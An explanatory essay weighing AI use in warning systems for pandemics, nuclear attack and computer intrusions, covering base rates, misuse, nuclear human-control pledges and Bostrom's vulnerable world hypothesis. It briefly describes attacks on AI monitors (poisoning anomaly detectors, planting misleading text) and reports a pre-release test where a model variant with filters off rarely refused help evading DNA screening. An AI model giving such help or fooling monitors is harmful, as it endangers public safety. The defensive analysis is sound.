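# Should AI be used to monitor catastrophic risks that it may also increase?

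## How warning systems work and where AI enters them

A warning system gathers signs of a danger and alerts people early enough for them to act. Armed forces use such systems to detect missile launches, health agencies use them to detect outbreaks, and most large organisations use them to detect break-ins to their computers. All three are adopting artificial intelligence (AI), mainly because sensors and computers now produce far more data than people can read. AI may also worsen the dangers it is used to detect. A model that helps a laboratory recognise a dangerous virus might help someone else make one, and software that misclassifies a harmless flash of heat as a missile could push a nuclear-armed state toward war.

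In this debate, a monitor is a system that watches for signs of a threat and reports them. An AI monitor does part of that work with machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples. How much good or harm it can do depends on which part of the work the AI does.

### From signal to decision

Every warning system collects signals, detects something unusual among them, assesses what it means, and ends in a decision about what to do. These four steps fit viruses, missiles and hackers alike, but official descriptions divide the process differently. The definition in *Early warning system*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), also includes preparations made before any hazard appears. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) summarises a 2011 instruction from US Strategic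 Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces. The instruction, which newer rules may have replaced, divides missile warning into detection, discrimination (telling launches that threaten US interests from those that do not) and notification of command centres.

At the collecting step, AI mostly lets warning systems draw on more sources. Language software scans news and other public reports for unusual illness. One such system, HealthMap, detected early COVID-19 cases in China as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Missile warning starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and ground radars. AI's task there is to combine data from different sources. In September 2026 the Pentagon was seeking software to merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence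 reports. The Defense Innovation Unit's request to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, allows at most five seconds between receiving data and displaying it. Cyber defence starts with logs, which are computers' running records of logins, commands and file accesses. Machine learning can link the same user's entries across separate machines.

Detection separates the few unusual signals from the many ordinary ones. Deep-learning models can search the genetic data in a sample for known pathogens. The US Space Force has funded a missile-warning tool, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which uses dozens of features of a track, such as its speed and altitude, to separate real events from false ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares two approaches that cyber defenders choose between. A signature detector looks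 for patterns already known to be hostile, so it tends to miss new attacks. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a computer or a user and flags departures from it. Biologists face the same choice. SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, warns that someone could engineer a pathogen to match nothing on any list of known pathogens, so it favours metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, including that of unknown organisms.

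The assessing step turns a flag into a threat assessment, a judgement of whether there is a threat, from whom, and how likely and serious it is. SecureBio now passes flagged genetic sequences to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for a first review, because its human reviewers risked getting more flags than they could handle. In missile warning, the main safeguard at this step is dual phenomenology, which is older than modern AI. This practice, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), uses two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its new software to attribute events to particular actors and attach a confidence score to each alert. In a company's security team, a language model can collect the log entries around an alarm and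 draft an account of what the intruder seems to have done.

At the decision step, AI has the smallest official role where the stakes are highest. Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action. Health officials use models to forecast outbreaks and allocate supplies, but make the decisions themselves. Cyber defence allows more automation, and security software can lock an account or disconnect a machine from the network without human approval. Missile defence may also become more automated. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for alerts that either an analyst or an automated workflow can use. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, links this request to a shortage of interceptors, which forces operators to decide quickly where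 to use them.

### How long there is to decide, and what can be undone

Long-range missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time. A Congressional Research Service brief cites an estimate that, allowing for the time that warning and launch procedures take, a president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. But a president can choose to wait, because submarine-based missiles might survive an attack, and bombers that take off on a warning can turn around. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, argues for better assessment because the earlier officials can characterise an event accurately, the more time they have to consult and weigh options.

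Computer intrusions usually leave hours to days for a response, although an automated attack can do its damage faster. Most mistaken responses can be reversed by unlocking the account or reconnecting the server. Each mistake loses some hours of work, and those losses add up. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding.

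Outbreak warnings work on a scale of days to weeks. Many countries have adopted the 7-1-7 target, which Global Health NOW (2026) describes as detecting an outbreak within seven days of the first case, notifying the authorities within one day, and completing the early response within seven more. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) draws on 1,680 outbreaks and finds no health system that meets the target every time. Much of the delay comes before the outbreak is detected. Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* describes a 2025 whooping cough outbreak in Vanuatu in which detection took 26 days, notification one day and the early response 24. AFENET's *Strengthening outbreak detection and response in Tanzania* covers 14 events with a median detection time of 4.5 days, and still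 names early detection as the key gap. Responding can also do lasting damage, such as lost trade and culled animals, that a government cannot undo by withdrawing a public warning or lifting a travel restriction.

Slow detection is the bottleneck in responding to outbreaks, so an AI monitor that finds one a week sooner relieves it. Satellites detect a missile launch almost at once, but people then have little time to think.

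Reversibility also affects how readily a monitor should raise an alarm. Under the Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses, troops within range of short-range missiles get the fastest possible report, and their commanders accept more false ones, because the warning serves mainly to let people protect themselves. Warning of an attack on the United States has to be unambiguous because it could lead to a nuclear response. Much of the information for both kinds of warning comes from the same satellites. According to the instruction, the trade-off between performing the warning task and issuing false reports can be adjusted, but no setting eliminates false reports.

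### How often an alarm is real

Three numbers describe that trade-off. The hit rate is the share of real events that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is how often the real event occurs among all the cases the monitor examines. Writing *h*, *f* and *b* for these, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

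P(real | alarm) = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose one case in 10,000 is a real event, and the monitor has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of a million cases, 100 are real, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless cases, or 9,999. Just under 1% of its 10,098 alarms are therefore real. Axelsson works through the same figures for a medical test and says the result surprised him.

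The alarm is still useful because it has raised the probability of a real event about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. That is a strong reason to investigate, though far too weak to justify anything irreversible. Making the alarms more trustworthy depends mainly on lowering the false-alarm rate. Cutting it from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real, while raising the hit rate from 99% to 100% would change almost nothing. A second detector can also help, provided the two are not wrong at the same time.

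In an example from his own field, intrusion detection, Axelsson imagines a small network with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. He expected the problem to grow, because faster computers produce more records without producing more intruders. More sensitive sensors also yield more false tracks, according to a manager at Northrop Grumman, the contractor for the Space Force tool, quoted by C4ISRNET.

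Real systems show similar proportions. In *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a Space Force announcement, Sodders (2023) reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. In a trial on more than 100,000 past tracks, the machine-learning tool could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real one. This would save a lot of labour but still leave about 240 false tracks for each real one. The trial may also have included too few real events to show that the tool rarely misses one. Sodders does not say how many there were, but if the mix in the trial matched daily operations, there were only about 80, and a tool that misses one real event in 50 could easily detect all 80.

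SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory tested a program that looks for signs of genetic engineering in wastewater. The program raised 14 alerts from 35 billion pairs of sequence fragments. Thirteen were false alarms that a reviewer could quickly dismiss, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. Detection and assessment are separate steps because even a correct detection, like this one, may not be a sign of a new outbreak.

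For nuclear attack the formula runs into a further difficulty, because nobody has a measured base rate to put into it.

### Four channels of amplification

Amplification is any way in which AI raises the risk being monitored. It can happen through misuse, error, attacks on the monitoring system, or rivals' reactions.

Misuse is possible wherever the skill that recognises a threat also helps to create one. The National Academies committee judged that the limits and gains of AI biology tools apply equally to beneficial and harmful uses. One of its examples is a model that has learned which viral sequences are associated with severe disease. A surveillance laboratory would want that model to assess an unfamiliar virus, and a weapon maker could use it to design one. In computing, the clearest case is finding software flaws, since defenders and attackers search for the same ones. Missile warning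 is different because a program that classifies rocket plumes does not help anyone build a rocket.

A warning system's errors do harm by affecting what people do. A false alarm can provoke a damaging response, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who argue that acting promptly on the false warnings of the Cold War would have triggered global nuclear war. A system that misses an event can leave people worse off than having no system if they had stopped watching for the event in other ways. Frequent false alarms also make people stop responding, so they miss real events. Axelsson, drawing on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, concludes that most operators would lose trust in a device well before half its alarms were false.

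An adversary can attack a monitor and use it for its own ends. Axelsson notes that an intruder can train an anomaly detector to treat hostile activity as ordinary, and he expected attacks on detectors to increase as more organisations installed them. An adversary might also set off false alarms to provoke a response or exhaust the people who answer them. An attack can do wider damage when warning systems share equipment. Hayes points out that a fault or cyberattack in the American infrared satellite system could affect regional and national warning at the same time.

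Rivals can react badly even to a monitor that works perfectly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* lists among its nuclear concerns that AI-enhanced surveillance could reduce the deterrent value of nuclear stockpiles. The reasoning is that deterrence depends on each side's confidence that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. If one side can track the other's mobile launchers or submarines, the other has reason to keep its forces on higher alert or to fire sooner in a crisis. The side with the monitor may have built it only for better warning, but its rival cannot verify that.

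### Narrow tools and general models

These channels apply to some kinds of AI more than others. The Space Force tool has a narrow job, using the features of a track to help sort real tracks from false ones, and there is almost nothing in it to misuse. It can still make errors, particularly on weapons unlike those in its training data, so Northrop Grumman plans to add new foreign missiles to the training set as they appear. An adversary who understood the tool could also try to make a real launch look false.

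General models can do many kinds of work, and misuse is their distinctive problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) observes that a system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments. General models' errors are also harder to measure. Engineers can estimate a yes-or-no classifier's hit rate and false-alarm rate from past cases, but a general model may return a paragraph of reasoning that is partly right. An attacker can also plant misleading text for the model to read.

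A specialised tool can still be dangerous if it works in a dangerous field, as do models that design or predict biological molecules. The developers of one such model, AlphaFold 3, had planned to block work on certain viruses, and the National Academies committee heard that this kept vaccine researchers from using it on mpox for several weeks. A laboratory that uses a general model already on sale to review its alarms adds little to the risk of misuse, because most of that risk arose when the developer built and released the model. But the decision to use the model as a monitor does create risks from errors, attacks and the reactions of rivals.

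### Three views

Some argue that governments should adopt AI monitors widely and soon because the threats are growing anyway. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes this argument about engineered pathogens and the neglect of early detection. Others would keep AI out of certain warning systems, especially nuclear ones, because one error there could outweigh all the gains. A third group would decide each use separately, an approach similar to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for approval rules that get stricter as the risk rises.

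## The case for using AI monitors widely and soon

Supporters of wide and early adoption argue that withholding AI from defenders would leave people less protected without removing the danger. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread anyway. They also think that defences take longer to build than attacks, and that warning systems already collect more data than people can read.

### How well the premises hold

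OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, assumes in its June 2026 plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, that AI's ability to assist with biology will keep spreading. It wants to build the strongest defensive uses with trusted partners before less responsible people can use similar models for harm. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior US policymakers, supports OpenAI's assumption by noting that anyone can download an open model, modify it and run it without a company's oversight. The Commission also cites uplift trials, which measure how much more people can do with AI than without it. In these trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model.

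Turning a written plan into a weapon is still difficult. OpenAI notes that biology is physical and that progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing, which must slow attackers as well as defenders. Governments have also sometimes kept a dangerous technology from spreading. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far. He doubts that such restraint can last forever, because whoever finds a deniable way to cheat gets ahead. AI models are also harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because an open model can be copied by downloading it, whereas a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

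Def
ences take time to build because many need more than software. An outbreak-warning network needs sampling sites, laboratories, reference data and trained staff, and the Commission wants datasets, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis. An attacker needs only one method that works and can choose when to use it. This makes timing important. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by two researchers who want to speed up protective uses of AI, argues that even a small speed-up could be crucial if it means that a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to counter.

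The claim about data depends least on forecasts, since the Space Force already has thousands of potential missile events to sort each month. But while too much data is a reason to use some kind of software, it is a weaker reason to use general models, because a narrow classifier may be enough.

Even if all the premises are true, they address only the worry about misuse. A defender who does not use the monitor still avoids the risks from its errors, from attacks on it and from rivals' reactions to it.

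### What supporters propose

OpenAI plans to equip defenders through trusted access, speed up work on vaccines and other countermeasures, build early-warning systems, strengthen diagnosis and response, and measure the results. For early warning, it suggests using AI for metagenomic sequencing, sorting pathogen data, and combining clinical, agricultural and environmental signals. It wants this work to strengthen existing surveillance institutions, not replace them. The main tool is GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI introduced in April 2026.

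Trusted access means giving a powerful model, or one with fewer restrictions, only to vetted defenders. OpenAI says government scientists, national laboratories, universities, companies and non-profit groups could qualify. It says it will control and monitor their use and can narrow or revoke access. It excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make pathogens more harmful. Access has widened quickly. In May, the Rosalind Biodefense programme opened the model to selected developers and US government partners. In September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), it became available to eligible organisations worldwide, and in October OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for university laboratories. Each new organisation may use the model well, but it also adds staff to vet and accounts that someone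 could steal.

OpenAI also says that evaluation must cover "both sides of the ledger", meaning misuse and defensive benefit, and its own testing has started to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety document for a later version, includes tests of dangerous biological knowledge and tests of benefit in medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life-sciences research. A good score on the benefit tests is evidence that the model can help scientists, but field data is needed to show whether it helps a health agency find outbreaks sooner.

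The Commission made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its long-running biodefence programme in July 2026, and it proposes six areas of investment:

- surveillance, forecasting and anomaly detection across human, animal, plant and environmental data;
- diagnostics, countermeasures and response planning;
- forensic tools that help determine where a pathogen came from and whether someone used AI to design it;
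- watermarks and other ways to trace sequences designed with AI;
- secure facilities for testing models before release, including open ones;
- screening of DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and other places where a digital design could become physical material.

Besides monitoring for outbreaks, the Commission wants to monitor the steps an attacker would take to make a pathogen, partly because existing checks have weakened. It cites research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed their genetic sequences. The Commission also claims that biology models can sort surveillance data faster and more cheaply than any earlier method, but it cites two OpenAI product announcements, which are weak evidence of performance.

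Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, bases his case for AI in nuclear warning on the value of better detection. Supporters cannot rely on the claim that dangerous capabilities are spreading, since misuse is hardly an issue in this field. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to exclude AI from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. He wants AI throughout NC3 except in the decision to use nuclear weapons. He argues that leaving the initial decision to the president has little downside, while automating it would add substantial risk for minimal benefit.

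Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director at the National Security Council, agrees in the same interview that faster analysis might give a president more time. But he thinks AI could introduce new ways for the system to fail, and he mentions other experts' concern that adversaries could feed it fabricated information. McGuire answers that AI can also help expose fabrications. He is much more worried about submarines, because he expects AI to make them much harder to hide by picking faint signals out of noise.

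Buterin wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, but without handing more power to central authorities. He calls this d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In a scenario set in 2042, he imagines that wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis of social media have already stopped two potential pandemics. When a third threatens, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect the new virus. About 60% of them follow simple precautions, which is enough to end the outbreak when combined with widespread air filtering.

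OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* uses the phrase "defensive acceleration" too, but trusted access doesn't meet Buterin's condition, because one company decides who counts as a defender. However, giving everyone the model would also give it to attackers. Buterin would avoid this problem by choosing tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, which clearly include air testers but might not include a general biology model.

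Forethought's researchers apply similar reasoning to AI applications, including pathogen monitoring, that could reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. They recommend collecting specialised training data, adapting existing models to the task, persuading developers to allocate computing power to it, and removing obstacles unrelated to AI. A single organisation can start this work without anyone's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many people to cooperate. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) concede in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* that companies might soon have built the same tools anyway, or that better models might make the work obsolete. They therefore favour projects that the market neglects. Outbreak warning may be one, since most of the people it protects never pay for it directly.

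### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a longer-term argument for monitoring, based on technologies that nobody has invented yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. No government could have removed all those materials, and sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city.

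The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems.
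- People have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

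If a new technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction, states would have to intercept people as they began to prepare an attack. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would classify what each person was doing, and officers would review anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

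False alarms would be a severe problem. Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, even a system that caught every plotter could flag no more than 1 in 10,000 innocent people without exceeding that ratio.

Bostrom also describes the objection that such a system could be used for oppression. It could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs, and people who knew they were always being recorded might stop saying anything unconventional. Building the system only for emergencies would not remove the danger, because a later government could switch it on. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism".

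Bostrom's main reply is that a surveillance system would take years to build, but the public might have only hours or days between learning of a black ball and suffering its effects. A state could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. It could also require several independent parties to consent before anyone used the system, and show officials only the information they needed. Bostrom adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. He leaves open how well these safeguards would work in practice and whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

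Buterin rejects centralised control of this kind because the centre is often itself a source of risk, citing among other examples the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that COVID-19 spreads through the air. Others question the hypothesis itself. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns about relying too much on governance. The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But Bostrom's paper argues that for some technologies one such person anywhere would be enough. He thinks halving the number of such people might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

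The oppression objection is much weaker against the monitors now under discussion. A wastewater sampler looks for pathogens and does not need to identify anyone. Bostrom lists outbreak monitoring among the protective technologies to speed up. He also suggests limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, which would restrict far fewer people than making everyone wear a monitoring tag around their neck. Checking DNA orders or the users of a biology model involves watching people, so the objection applies there to some extent. Nuclear risk needs a different argument. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could as easily worsen dangers from states as reduce them.

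### Sharing a model or building a stronger one

The case for early adoption is strongest for models that already exist. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's current flagship model as highly capable on biology benchmarks, and OpenAI has released it to the public. Denying such a model to a disease-surveillance team would do almost nothing to stop an attacker. Giving the team a version with weaker safeguards is riskier, because safeguards strongly affect what a user can get. An early variant that SecureBio tested with OpenAI's external filters switched off rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards refused these requests throughout.

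The case for building a stronger model also assumes that defenders will gain more from having it early than attackers will gain when it spreads. Defences are slow to set up, which counts against this assumption. Suppose attackers can get an equivalent model one year after a developer builds it, and a warning network that uses the model takes two years to set up. Even if defenders receive the model on the first day, their network will be ready a year after attackers get the model. Building the model sooner would bring both dates forward and leave the gap unchanged. Starting work on the laboratories and sampling sites before the model exists would narrow the gap, and so would slowing the model's spread.

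Developers can answer that someone else will build the model if they do not. That may be true, but it is a weaker defence for companies at the frontier, which help set the pace for everyone else. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect some tools to have little effect on general AI progress. Where the effect is larger, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the extra time the world would have to prepare without it. Choosing a narrow target can help, and Forethought recommends performance measures that improve the intended skill while affecting other skills as little as possible.

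Buterin found a similar criticism of his own position the most compelling. Some AI safety researchers told him that if superintelligence may be only a few years away, speeding up good technologies is not enough and governments must also slow down dangerous ones. He now supports legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. So someone can support spreading AI monitors quickly and still oppose a race to build stronger models.

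### Companies that sell both

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the case it makes. It develops models that might help attackers, and it sells defenders GPT-Rosalind, which has had published prices since October 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that the company covers access costs for participants in Rosalind Biodefense. Free access has public value, but it can make agencies dependent on a product they may later have to buy. In its plan, OpenAI asks governments to fund testing facilities and modernise their purchasing rules, both of which could help it sell to them. Anthropic is in a similar position in cyber defence with Project Glasswing, its effort to find software flaws with AI.

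Tech Times' *OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Opens GPT-Rosalind to Vetted Partners* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined rivals in warning Congress about AI and bioweapons days after the company launched the programme. The warning may well be sincere, and it is consistent with the Commission's assessment. Altman also signed an open letter in June supporting mandatory screening of DNA orders. This is a sensible measure, but its direct burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers. By contrast, no federal framework requires AI developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model, as the Commission points out.

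OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from people who do not sell the product, though it does not make the argument wrong. OpenAI promises to support independent evaluations, and SecureBio's assessment of misuse and safeguards led OpenAI to fix a gap before release. A health agency deciding whether to buy the model also needs an independent trial of how much sooner the model would detect an outbreak than cheaper, narrower software would.

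## The case for keeping AI out of some warning systems

There are two separate arguments for keeping AI out of some warning systems. The first is that AI should not be used for particular tasks, above all nuclear threat assessment, where a single error might kill millions of people. This argument applies even to a narrow program that nobody could misuse. The second is that protective uses do not justify building more dangerous general models, however well those models might work as monitors. A person can accept either argument without the other. For example, someone who fears a mistaken nuclear launch may still welcome general models in outbreak surveillance.

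### Nuclear threat assessment

Arms control groups argue for keeping AI out of particular tasks, though the leading ones would not remove it from missile warning completely. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that promotes limits on weapons. His *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) calls for a physical gap between warning software and the authority to launch. He would also forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets. He shares the view that language models are too brittle and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions, which comes close to a ban at the assessing step.

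The first argument for keeping AI out of some warning systems is that some errors leave no chance to recover. If a state launches a missile on a false alarm and does not survive the retaliation, it cannot undo the mistake and learn from it the way a security team can after a mistaken response.

Irreversibility also makes a dangerous tool hard to recognise. Suppose the existing system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a nuclear war by mistake. An AI tool halves that chance but introduces an unfamiliar kind of error, with its own 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a war. The total risk rises by half, to 1.5 in 1,000 each year. Yet either system would probably run for 50 years without a war, and officials who saw fewer false alarms every month would conclude that the tool was working.

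The argument has less force against software that can only cast doubt on an alarm. If such a tool wrongly labels a real attack a false alarm, the president loses time, but submarines at sea might still be able to retaliate. A tool that wrongly confirms an attack may lead the president to start a war.

Machine learning also needs examples, and there are none of a large nuclear attack. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London research institute Chatham House, Marion Messmer (2025) warns that a system trained on other crises may miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one, because nuclear crises are rare and depend on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. This objection is strong against software that judges whether an attack is under way, but weaker against software that detects missiles, because test flights and space launches provide plenty of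 examples of rocket exhaust. Messmer's worry about opaque reasoning also applies only to neural networks, which learn patterns from data. A program that follows fixed rules gives the same answer each time, and people can trace how it got there.

Leaders and officers could catch some of the software's errors, but they may have only minutes to do it. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. He also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who fears that software which merges many sources into one picture may give leaders false confidence in it. That worry applies to the software the Defense Innovation Unit is seeking. Messmer points out that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even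 though human operators were involved.

Kimball's physical gap would stop software from launching a missile, but it would not stop a president from launching one because the software had reported an attack. Kimball calls human involvement necessary but insufficient. He also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time whether or not the warning system used AI. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Jack Higgins (2025) suggests that decision-makers should always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources, and that the warning system should still work with the AI switched off. Higgins would also consider using several algorithms trained on different data.

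Higgins fears that rival states will react by rushing to automate, and so shorten the decision time that AI was meant to extend. Kimball shares the concern that AI tracking of nuclear forces could prompt a first strike in a crisis, and adds that it could lead the tracked countries to build more weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Its precedent is the Soviet "dead hand", a system intended to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

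The evidence on how fast the United States is adopting AI for nuclear purposes is mixed. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI was now integral to the command's mission. In June, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both accounts can be true, since the command does much besides missile warning.

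### What states have promised

Most government promises about human control of nuclear weapons concern the decision to use them. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over that decision. Messmer describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, but the wording is looser. If a president ordered a strike because AI software had reported an attack, a human would still have controlled the decision.

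The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), a fact sheet last reviewed in July, collects statements from seven nuclear-armed states. It has none from Israel or North Korea. The main ones differ in scope:

| Date | Who made the statement | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | Its nuclear weapons, through political control "at all times" |
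| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | China | All relevant weapons systems |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | United States | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
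| May 2026 | Russia | The nuclear field, where human judgement plays "a decisive role" |

Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 it endorsed an international document that repeats the "informing and executing" wording.

On a natural reading, the American, British and French promises cover warning systems, because warnings and threat assessments are part of "informing" a president's decision. But the promises require human involvement without excluding AI, so an analyst who approved an AI assessment after a few seconds' thought might satisfy them. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" does not settle how much involvement is enough, because it concerns a person who selects targets and authorises attacks on them, and a warning system does neither.

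The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also reports a lack of shared definitions. Russia has opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it.

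The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. A year later it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), in which member states demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". This wording covers warning systems that belong to NC3, but it accepts that some of them will contain AI. The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to declare that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Its preamble expresses concern about false outputs and shorter response times, but the operative paragraphs set no limits on either.

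The countries that the resolution is meant to restrain did not support it. A United Nations press release records 118 votes in favour, 44 abstentions and nine against, including the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind also do not legally bind states. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. American diplomats said the broader resolution could lead to centralised global control of the technology.

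The latest promise came out of talks between Xi and US President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two governments describe it differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to always remain under human control, but the account does not connect AI with nuclear weapons or military decisions. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*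 (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

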